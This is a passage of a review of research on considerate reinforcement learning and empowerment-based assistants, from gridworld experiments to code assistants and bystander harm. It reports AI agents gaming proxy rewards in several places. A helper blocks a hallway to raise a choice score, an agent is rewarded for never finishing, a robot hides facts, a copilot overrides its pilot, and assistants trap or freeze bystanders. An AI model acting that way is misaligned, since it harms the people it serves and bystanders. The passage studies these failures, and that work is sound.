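The first threshold is so low because the designers penalized the stranded worker 100 points for not finishing, on top of the 23 points it lost for steps. If the penalty had been only 5 points, the stranded worker would have scored −28, which is better than the −33 it gets when the AI returns the key on its way out. The AI would then have left with the key at any coefficient below 3. A worker that gives up early loses few points for steps, so the method protects it only if someone has set a large enough penalty for not finishing.

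In another experiment the workers came one after the other, and the AI could also carry spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory for its successor. Leaving the wood took an extra 12 points off its score. The researchers trained the AI at 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7. Whenever α₂ was above zero, the AI returned the key. At high values it also carried the materials and left the key near the door where its successor would come in. The two workers' combined score was highest at an intermediate value and then fell. That fall is to be expected, since an AI with α₂ = 7 will give up as many as 7 of its own points to save somebody else one.

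Even at equal weights, the help can benefit others more than it burdens the AI. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen tests, the AI used one step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps. In the allergy test from the first section, the considerate AI took both steps needed to disinfect the kitchen, so the next cook could work as usual.

### A garden, a fence and a third traveller

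In the garden experiment, three agents travel separately from the same corner of a grid to the same exit, losing a point per step. Agent 1 is the AI. Agent 2 owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The AI gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1 each.

When α₂ = 0, the AI walks through the garden. When α₂ = 1, it takes the longer way round. When α₂ = 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, so agent 3 also has to take the longer way.

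If agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden once, and the detour adds d steps, then the fence is worth building when 20α₂ > 50 + d, which requires α₂ to be a little above 2.5. At α₂ = 10, the owner's loss counts as 200, which easily outweighs agent 3's extra steps. Without the weights, the fence would not be worth building, because it would lose 50 + d points to save 20.

The owner's protection depends entirely on the 20 points. If the designers had left the flowers out of her reward function, the AI would have crossed the garden at any value of α₂. Even with them included, it would cross whenever the detour would lose it more than 20α₂ points. The formula has no separate term for her ownership of the garden.

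### Keeping skills usable

Another version rewards the AI for leaving other agents able to use their skills. A skill here is a ready-made routine, such as collecting a package, together with the set of states I from which an agent can start it. On finishing, the AI receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{I}P(I)\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in I]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the skill can start from the final state and 0 if it can't. With all skills equally likely, the bonus is proportional to how many of them remain usable. It does not matter how well they would turn out.

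The researchers tried this version in the mail-room layout from the first section, with each of the five later agents equally likely to come next. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1, the AI left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. Raising α₂ to 5 made it use a room that four could enter, and raising it to 25 made it walk to the common area, which all five could reach. Each additional agent's access is worth α₂/5 points, so access for the fifth agent, E, is worth one step at α₂ = 5 and five steps at α₂ = 25. Whether E gets a package therefore depends on how far away the common area is.

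With a negative weight, the same formula rewards the AI for hindering a skill. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an AI that might fence out a deer whose skill is eating vegetables.

They also suggest, but did not test, multiplying each usable skill by the value its owner can expect from it. This would backfire in a world like theirs, where every step subtracts a point. A skill that takes nine steps would add −9 to the AI's score if its owner could start it and 0 if she couldn't, so the AI would score higher by making the skill unusable.

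### Finishing, comparing and guessing

In the turn-taking version, the AI receives the others' expected losses only when it finishes, so it may do better never to finish. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the AI loses a point on every step, both caring coefficients are 1, and the AI could finish on its next step, after which the others can expect −33. Finishing scores −1 − 0.9 × 33 = −30.7, while wandering forever scores −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

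Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that the AI will not wander forever if there is no discounting, all of its own rewards are negative, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. Wandering forever then loses infinitely many points, while finishing loses a finite number. Their own experiments had no discounting and deducted points for every step, so the problem never arose. However, without discounting, the turn-taking version does not penalize the AI for keeping people waiting, because the next worker's value function starts only when the AI leaves. The researchers suggest that this version suits a household robot that works while the residents are out.

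The problem of comparing people's rewards is harder to fix. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying her caring coefficient by ten. In the garden, 20 points for trampled flowers and 1 point for a step were comparable because the designers chose both numbers, but real people's rewards have no common unit. Designers could try to correct for this by adjusting the coefficients, but the researchers admit they may not be able to tell which values are right.

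The largest gap in the method is how the AI would get the other agents' value functions. The 2021 paper suggests observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but the experiments used none of these. Where the AI needed value functions, the researchers trained the other agents first and then gave the AI theirs. An AI with the wrong value functions may do harm while its own score indicates that everyone is well off, and anyone whose value function is missing has no protection. In the 2021 paper, the researchers also hoped to cover passive things such as the climate and waterways, which would need value functions written for them.

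### Using the AI's own experience instead

An AI could avoid the need for other people's value functions by using its own as a stand-in. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an AI imagine swapping places with another agent and estimate how well it would do there by its own standards. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The empathic version trains another network towards this target:

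$$y^{\text{emp}}=\beta\, y+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s^{\text{emp}},a')$$

Here y is the AI's ordinary estimate of its own value, s^emp is the next state with the two agents swapped, and β is a selfishness weight. With β = 1, the AI is an ordinary self-interested learner.

In one gridworld, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for each step it survived, up to 500. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right hurt the other. Selfish robots hurt the cat more often, which made survival easier because the cat was the only danger in the room and left once injured. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less and took longer to learn, but they eventually learned to survive alongside it.

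In another gridworld, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to its collector, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before, so a robot with five batteries would get 0.5 from the next, while a human with none would get 1. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with less reward than the human.

Swapping places works for batteries because both agents want the same thing, but it fails when their needs differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would do a cat no good. They compare their method, empathic Q-learning, to the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you, and contrast it with the "platinum rule" of treating others as *they* would like to be treated. Considerate reinforcement learning follows the platinum rule,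 which requires someone to find out what the others would like. Empathic Q-learning also handles only one other agent, and the experiments supplied the view from the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, kept the change of position but replaced the AI's own goal with N random ones. Their AI learns from its own experience how well it could pursue each goal from each state, and then applies those estimates to the other agent's situation:

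$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)\big)$$

As in attainable utility preservation, ∅ means doing nothing. The AI adds this term to its task reward and subtracts a penalty for reducing its own attainable values.

The test was based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. The robot had to reach a goal square and earned nothing for saving people or sparing vats. Anyone who entered a vat, including the robot, was stuck until the episode ended. The robot could therefore learn from its own accidents that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal.

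When the vat holding the person stood in the robot's way, a robot with only its task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, because smashing the vat was a shortcut. Adding a penalty for the robot's own lost possibilities cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, and adding the empathy term as well raised it to 99.8%. Penalising side effects without considering the person therefore left her much worse off than using the task reward alone. Tong and colleagues also tested empathic Q-learning, which did badly when a rescue required a detour.

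Tong and colleagues' method needs no information about what the other person wants. Because the goals are random, it measures her ability to pursue goals in general, which is closer to empowerment than to wellbeing. But the estimates are based on the robot's own body and abilities. Tong and colleagues defend this by arguing that agents in the same environment can expect similar results from their actions. That assumption can fail when abilities differ, as when a tall cook puts the salt on a shelf that a shorter person can't reach.

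### What the other person knows

The original formulas also assume that other people can see the whole world. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended the method to people who see only part of it. An epistemic side effect is a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the AI's task did not require. If a robot moves someone's plates while she is out, her belief about where they are becomes false, even though nobody told her anything untrue.

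Her expected reward now depends on both the state and the history h of what she has observed, because her history determines what she will do and the result depends on the state. The value function therefore becomes V(h, s). When the AI finishes, it receives α₂ times the expected value of V(h, s′).

The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen, where a person could not see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot needed utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from one on the right. Putting everything back in the corner was quickest for the robot, but a person looking for dishes then lost 7 points, and a person who would check only one cupboard never found them. A robot that planned as though the person could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which was closer to her. She then lost a point when she wanted utensils, because she looked in the corner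 first. The robot that took her beliefs into account returned each item to its original cupboard and lost 4 points itself by doing so.

In another test, a sign warned of a wet floor that the person could not otherwise detect. The considerate robot lost 2 points by walking around the sign. The other robots knocked it over, and the person slipped and lost 10 points.

The last test is less reassuring, because the considerate robot protected a person by keeping a fact from her. A cupboard contained expired food. If the robot left the door open, the person would see the food but not that it had expired, eat it and lose 8 points. The robot closed the door. None of the actions that the paper lists would have let it warn her instead. Even if one had, the robot would have earned more reward for warning her than for hiding the food only if the warning led to a better score. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge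 that their formula can penalise the losses that false beliefs lead to, but not the beliefs themselves. They also wrote the person's possible policies by hand. For real people, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how she behaves.

### Serving several people over time

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same formulas as a way for an AI to serve people whose values differ. They describe the garden experiment again and suggest ways to combine people's interests, such as giving larger caring coefficients to those who expect less, or letting members of a subgroup vote.

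A single score at the end can't show whether people took turns. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose scoring the whole history instead. One function records how well each person has done so far, another picks when to check, and a third combines the results. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend got the kind of food they prefer and multiplies the counts. If no two friends share a taste, two dinners for each friend gives a score of 2⁵ = 32. Six dinners for one friend and one for each of the others gives 6, and leaving anyone out gives 0. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites this work when discussing a similar problem, which it leaves unsolved. A scoring rubric that represents one group of evaluators fairly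 may not represent another group fairly.

Klassen and colleagues also point out that an AI may change what people want, and that similar preferences are easier to satisfy than varied ones. In considerate reinforcement learning, the designers fix every value function before the AI starts, so this problem doesn't arise, but it could with the restaurant assistant. If its bookings gradually led all five friends to prefer noodles, ten noodle dinners would score 10⁵, or 100,000, compared with 32 for treating their original tastes fairly.

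## Does increasing a person's empowerment help that person?

Considerate reinforcement learning works only if the designers know what other people want, and often they don't. Rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment avoids this problem. The hope is that someone with more control over her surroundings can use that control to get whatever she wants.

Most experiments on this idea date from before 2025. They used small programs trained from scratch for a single game or grid, and the person being helped was usually simulated. These experiments still matter because newer work on coding assistants builds on their arguments and failures.

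### Game companions and laws for robots

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), wanted a computer-controlled companion that could help a player even in a game whose rules kept changing. They gave it three duties: keep the player alive, support the player without getting in the way, and stay alive itself. None of these appears in the program as a rule. Instead, the companion picks the action with the highest expected total of three kinds of empowerment:

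$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{a_t}\Big(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^P]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^T]+\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^C]\Big)$$

𝔈^P is the player's empowerment, and 𝔈^C is the companion's. 𝔈^T is transfer empowerment, which measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives. The weights were 0.5 for 𝔈^P, 0.3 for 𝔈^T and 0.2 for 𝔈^C, and the calculation covered the next two moves.

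In a simple dungeon game, the companion shot an enemy that was aiming at the player, because a dead player has no empowerment. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, even though this reduced its own empowerment, because the transfer term rewarded it for staying where it could be useful. It also tended to stand diagonally from the player, where it did not block the player's moves.

Guckelsberger and colleagues had to fix two problems with the formula. In many games a wounded character moves as well as a healthy one, so a companion looking two moves ahead calculated no loss from a wound that would not kill the player within two moves. The researchers made characters' actions fail more often as their health fell. The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, because it treated all the player's possible moves, including shooting the companion, as equally likely, so the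 researchers left shots at the companion out of the calculation.

When enemies threatened both characters and the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged first and then came to the rescue. If the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. The evidence consists of descriptions of a few purpose-built rooms, and the researchers left it to later work to find out whether people would enjoy such a companion.

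*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses the same formula to create an enemy by putting a minus sign in front of the player's empowerment. The transfer term stays positive because an enemy also has to stay close enough to affect the player.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. The laws are written in English, and nobody has defined "harm" in a way that a robot could compute. Salge and Polani proposed replacing the first law with the human's empowerment and the third with the robot's own. For the second, they used transfer empowerment from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot responds reliably to what the person does. The game companion's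 transfer term instead measured influence from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Salge and Polani preferred to measure the human's influence on the robot because control over a shared object is limited, and a robot rewarded for influencing a person might take control away from her.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's path but could not hurt the robot. Her empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam so that she could pass. This was true only when she was near enough to use the gap, so the robot had no reason to block the beam while she was elsewhere. The robot lowered her empowerment when it stood right next to her, because it was in her way.

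Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics for robots. They also warned that the method suits short-term dangers, such as a bullet or a pit. A robot would have to look much further ahead to accept restrictions that are meant to bring benefits later, such as environmental laws.

### Preserving and adding

Preserving a person's empowerment is quite a different aim from maximizing it, though Salge and Polani write of "maximizing, or at least preserving human empowerment" as though the two were nearly the same. A robot preserves a person's options if she can still do everything she could have done without it, and adds to them if she can also do something more. A robot left switched off in a cupboard preserves her options without adding any.

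A robot that maximises a person's empowerment may leave her worse off. Suppose she can reach four rooms from her hallway, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot bricks up her bedroom and opens five closets, she can reach eight rooms and has 3 bits, but she has nowhere to sleep. Checking that her empowerment never falls would not prevent this, because it rose, so somebody would have to check whether she can still reach each room.

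The dungeon scenarios tested the preservation of existing options, since the companion kept the player alive and out of its way but never gave the player a new ability. The robot that blocks the laser adds to what a person can do. Most later experiments tested adding options, although the case for using empowerment as a safety measure depends at least as much on preserving them.

### Clearing the way without knowing the destination

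Du and colleagues turned empowerment into a general recipe for assistance. Their assistant learns to maximise

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets how much the human's empowerment counts. The usual alternative, goal inference, watches what a person does, guesses where she is going and helps her get there. If the guess is wrong, the help may be useless or worse.

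In the paper's opening illustration, a robot controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot using goal inference might guess B and open only that door. A robot increasing her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

The gridworld experiment compared the two approaches. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person either in the centre of the grid or in a corner, and an assistant could push the blocks aside. The person headed straight for a goal that the assistant could not see. Each assistant had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

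| Assistant | Success from centre | Steps from centre | Success from corner | Steps from corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
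| Increases the variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so an assistant that fails half the time can look fast. Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, the assistant learned nothing new from her waiting, and neither of them moved again. An assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. They also concluded that goal inference is the better choice when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

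This experiment tests adding options in an easy case. The trapped person had almost no options to lose, and moving the blocks away helped with nearly any goal on the grid. The experiment provides little evidence about whether increasing empowerment helps a person whose possible goals call for conflicting kinds of help.

### Twenty people landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested the method on real people, using the video game Lunar Lander. A player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A copilot program could override the player's commands. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. One copilot was trained only on whether landings succeeded. The other also received a small bonus for the variance of the craft's final position,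 a proxy for empowerment.

The first tests used simulated pilots. A pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its flights alone, slightly fewer (8.5%) with the ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with the bonus copilot. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the two copilots performed about equally well, at 38.4% and 37.3%.

In the user study, 20 people practised for 25 flights and then flew 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Half started with each copilot, so that practice would not favour either. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

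The players' survey answers were less clear. On a seven-point scale, they rated the bonus copilot higher for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 against 5.55. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Players said the craft was steadier but they had less control over the side thrusters.

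The copilot helped people land, but the study doesn't establish that it did so by giving them more control. The variance measured what the craft could do with the player and the copilot both flying it. A plain reward for steady flight might have worked as well, but the study did not include one. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps the craft under control but never lands it. The user study also compared two copilots with each other and reported no success rate for people flying alone. Only the results from simulated pilots show what a pilot could do without help, so only those results can help show whether a copilot preserved that ability.

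### Opening a door and blocking a corridor

Franzmeyer and colleagues designed two small gridworlds, one to test whether a helper can add to a leader's options and another to test whether it can preserve them. In both, the leader wants an apple, and the helper is rewarded only according to a measure of how much choice the leader has. They trained the leader first, alongside a helper that moved at random, and then trained the helper.

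In the door world, the leader can reach the apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead or gave enough weight to later rewards, but otherwise it did nothing useful.

In the dead-end world, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow hallway. The leader can get it unaided as long as the helper stays out of the way. With a discount factor of 0.7, the helper did so when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short it stood in the entrance and permanently kept the leader out.

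The helper is rewarded for increasing the person's options, and this leads it to block the hallway, which stops her from doing the one thing she wants to do. When choice is measured by the squares she can reach within a step or two, it is lower in a narrow hallway than in the open. A helper that adds up her choice over time therefore scores higher if she never goes in. Over a long horizon, the hallway's squares count among the places she can reach from the open floor, so closing it off lowers her measured choice.

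Du and colleagues' method had the same trouble at other settings. It kept the hallway clear only at horizons of one and two steps and opened the door only at horizons of two to five, so only a two-step horizon worked in both worlds. A designer could hardly have known that beforehand.

Their larger experiments were more encouraging. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper's only reward was for the leader's immediate choice, meaning how varied the leader's next move was. The leader still collected about as many apples as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. The measure worked because a leader waiting beside an apple for its partner has only one sensible move, while a leader with a cooperative partner can choose among several apples. Immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19%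 with one that moved at random. Immediate choice would also be low for a leader with one excellent path, so a helper could raise it by making the leader less sure where to go.

In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the choice reward learned to protect a leader from three pursuers by getting in the pursuers' way. The leader was safer with them than with helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the choice reward arriving at every step, whereas the leader's reward mostly arrives when a pursuer catches the leader. If they are right, the advantage came from frequent feedback, which another well-designed reward could also provide. The experiment was about protecting the leader's freedom of movement from others, and it included a comparison with no helpers.

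The last experiment tested sharing resources rather than moving around a space. A helper received one unit each of three resources and divided them between two consumers, each of whom used only two of the three kinds. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper divided the resources at random. The failure rate was 8% with a helper that knew their preferences, and 7 to 8% with helpers that maximised the consumers' choice without knowing their preferences. None of these experiments involved human participants.

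### Learning which of her actions matter

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues turned their estimate of effective empowerment into a reward for an assistant. Each of their neural networks produces a list of numbers: φ from the state and both agents' actions, φ′ from the same input without the human's action, and ψ from a later state s⁺. Training adjusts the lists so that multiplying φ and ψ number by number and summing the results gives a high score if s⁺ is likely to follow. Researchers call such lists successor features or successor representations because they describe a situation by what tends to come after it.

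Subtracting one score from the other gives the assistant's reward:

$$r=\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+)\approx\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}$$

The approximation holds up to a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. In the room with four exits, suppose the person picks the north door and arrives in the north room. Knowing her choice raises the probability of that room from 1/4 to 1, so the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The assistant plays an episode, updates the networks, improves its policy with this reward, and repeats.

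Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

J is the human's expected reward, averaged over many possible goals, and β measures how consistently she picks better actions over worse ones. The inequality means that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The guarantee requires that γ is close to 1, that every state is reachable, and that goals are spread evenly over all the states. Real goals are far from evenly spread, since nobody cares about most arrangements of the objects in a kitchen. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a person with one particular goal can end up worse off even as the average rises.

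In Du and colleagues' gridworld with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the old one but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than the old one, which did worse than an assistant moving at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The human cook was a program trained to imitate human play. The scores are the rewards for the dishes:

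| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full and filling it was the obvious way to finish a dish. It did this because it was rewarded for increasing the effect of her actions.

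The Cramped Room results show how much depends on the way empowerment is estimated. An assistant trained on Du and colleagues' variance measure scored 5.1, compared with 69.3 for random moves. Both trained assistants were meant to increase the same person's empowerment, but this one nearly stopped her from cooking. The experiments test whether an assistant can increase empowerment, but they include no result for a cook working alone, so they can't show whether even the successful assistant left her able to do everything she could have done by herself. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from the simulated ones.

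### Code assistants that stop at a decision

Coding assistants often write too much. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion may then have to find and fix a wrong assumption in it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Empower to train an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

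The method starts from finished programs and needs no ratings from people. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the next few words or symbols, called tokens, are given the text so far. It then takes the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\{\,i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the tokens before the cut, π̂ is the language model's probability for the next i tokens together, and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which requires a product above 0.80, so the assistant would learn to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The language model was not given the problem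 that the program was meant to solve. With that information, it might have predicted the programmer's decisions with high probability too.

A token's entropy is only loosely connected to empowerment. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token can't exceed that token's entropy, so a token that anyone could predict gives her almost no control over what follows. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her much control. Whether she calls a counter i or k may be hard to predict, but it makes no difference to what the program does. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single sample and call this a rough approximation.

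In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and a smaller one played the assistant, on 554 competition problems. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens. The baselines included the assistant without extra training, the same assistant limited to ten tokens, and assistants trained to continue for ten or twenty tokens regardless of where the suggestion would then end.

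With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems using Empower and 7.0% using the best baseline. With the larger Llama 3.3 as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. In another pairing they were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference about the size of the statistical error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. The closest match in the detailed results is between the 28.2% score and a baseline that scored 9.7%, which was lower than the untrained assistant's score. None of the comparisons includes how many problems the programmer solved alone.

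In the user study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the untrained model limited to twenty tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
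| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower therefore made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The 78% is 14 people out of 18, and p = 0.015 is the chance that 14 or more would have picked Empower if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin. Counting equally lopsided results in either direction doubles that to 0.03. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions more relevant by 11 to 7, which could easily be chance. The version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps the preference and acceptance figures in its abstract but leaves out the 38% and the 192%.

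People evidently liked Empower better, but the reason is unclear. Its suggestions were fewer and half as long, and people may prefer any assistant that interrupts them less. They accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether participants finished sooner or solved more with either assistant, and nobody measured their empowerment. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. At η = 4, a continuation qualifies if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 16. Twenty tokens with a probability of 88% each would qualify, and they may well include a decision.

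The simulated tests measure whether the assistant adds to what a programmer can achieve. Participants in these experiments kept their options mostly because the editor let them ignore any suggestion or delete it later, rather than because the assistant left decisions to them. A bad suggestion therefore wasted little besides their attention. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that predict what a person would do next and do it automatically. The person would then have no suggestion to reject, and a wrong prediction could remove an option before she knew she had it.

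## What happens to bystanders when an assistant serves one person?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, the assistant had one person to help, and nobody else could be made worse off. But a hospital robot that fetches supplies for a nurse shares the corridor with patients, visitors and other staff.

Assistants based on language models already affect people who never chose to use them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 risks that arise when an assistant built for one user involves other people. For example, some scheduling agents committed to plans before finding out whether everyone was available. In those studies, researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the risks, only proposed responses to 70, and offered none for the other 16. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026)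 found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it analysed, but the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent did.

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested how this happens. They later revised the paper with Zhang as a co-author and renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

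### Measuring what a bystander loses

Bystander disempowerment is the fall in a bystander's effective empowerment, meaning the influence her actual behaviour has on later states, compared with what she would have had alongside a reference assistant:

$$D_B(\pi_A)=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here π_A is the assistant's policy, and π_ref is the reference assistant's. J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. If J_B is 20 bits with the reference assistant and 14 with the trained one, the bystander's disempowerment is 6 bits. A negative value means she gained empowerment.

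A trade-off action gives the user more control and the bystander less. Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant scored only on the user's control takes such an action whenever it is best for the user. Suppose an assistant has to move a crate left or right. Moving it left gives the user 2.0 bits of control and the bystander 0.5, and moving it right gives the user 1.9 and the bystander 2.0. The assistant moves it left because only the user's control counts towards its score, even though the user gains 0.1 bits and the bystander loses 1.5.

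One way to write the argument in symbols is to compare each action with what the reference assistant would do. Let A_U(s, a) be the user's gain if the assistant takes action a in state s and then behaves like the reference assistant, compared with behaving like the reference assistant from the start. Let A_B(s, a) be the bystander's gain, defined in the same way. A trade-off action has A_U > 0 and A_B < 0. Adding up the bystander's gains and losses along the trained assistant's path gives

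$$D_B(\pi_A)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_B(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The bystander is therefore worse off if she loses more from trade-off actions than she gains from the assistant's other actions. This equation treats her empowerment as a fixed property of each state, as the estimator in the experiments does.

This can happen even if the user and the bystander are not competing and the assistant has no hostile goal. But the theorem does not establish how often trade-off actions arise, which depends on the surroundings.

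### Disempower-Grid

To study how helping one person affects a bystander, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a simulated user, bystander and assistant. The user and bystander each earn a reward for reaching their goal square, though in some versions they must touch a key first. Both can stand on a shared goal at the same time, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. They can't walk through walls, boxes or each other.

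The first version of the paper used one hand-built layout for each of four kinds of assistant:

| Assistant | What it can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull | Walks around and pushes or pulls boxes next to it | It pushed a box that shut her in a hallway |
| Push only | Walks around and pushes boxes but can't pull them back | It helped the user less but harmed her about as much |
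| Move any | Has no body and can move any box by one square | It disempowered her by moving boxes |
| Move any and freeze | Can also freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze her more often as training went on |

These results held whether the assistant maximised estimated empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance measure, discrete choice or entropic choice.

In the hallway layout, the bystander lost her freedom unnecessarily. The user started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the bystander's way out. Stepping aside and leaving the box alone would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. An assistant scored only on how much it helps the user has no reason to choose the harmless option when two options are equally good for the user.

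Four hand-built examples show that disempowerment can happen, but not how often. The revised version therefore used random layouts on 5-by-5 grids, with 100 layouts for each of the four kinds of assistant. The reference assistant chose its actions uniformly at random. Some assistants maximised the user's estimated empowerment three steps ahead. Others used goal inference, which rewarded them for making the user more likely to reach her goal. The goal-inference assistants received the user's goal as an input, so wrong guesses about it can't explain the harm they did.

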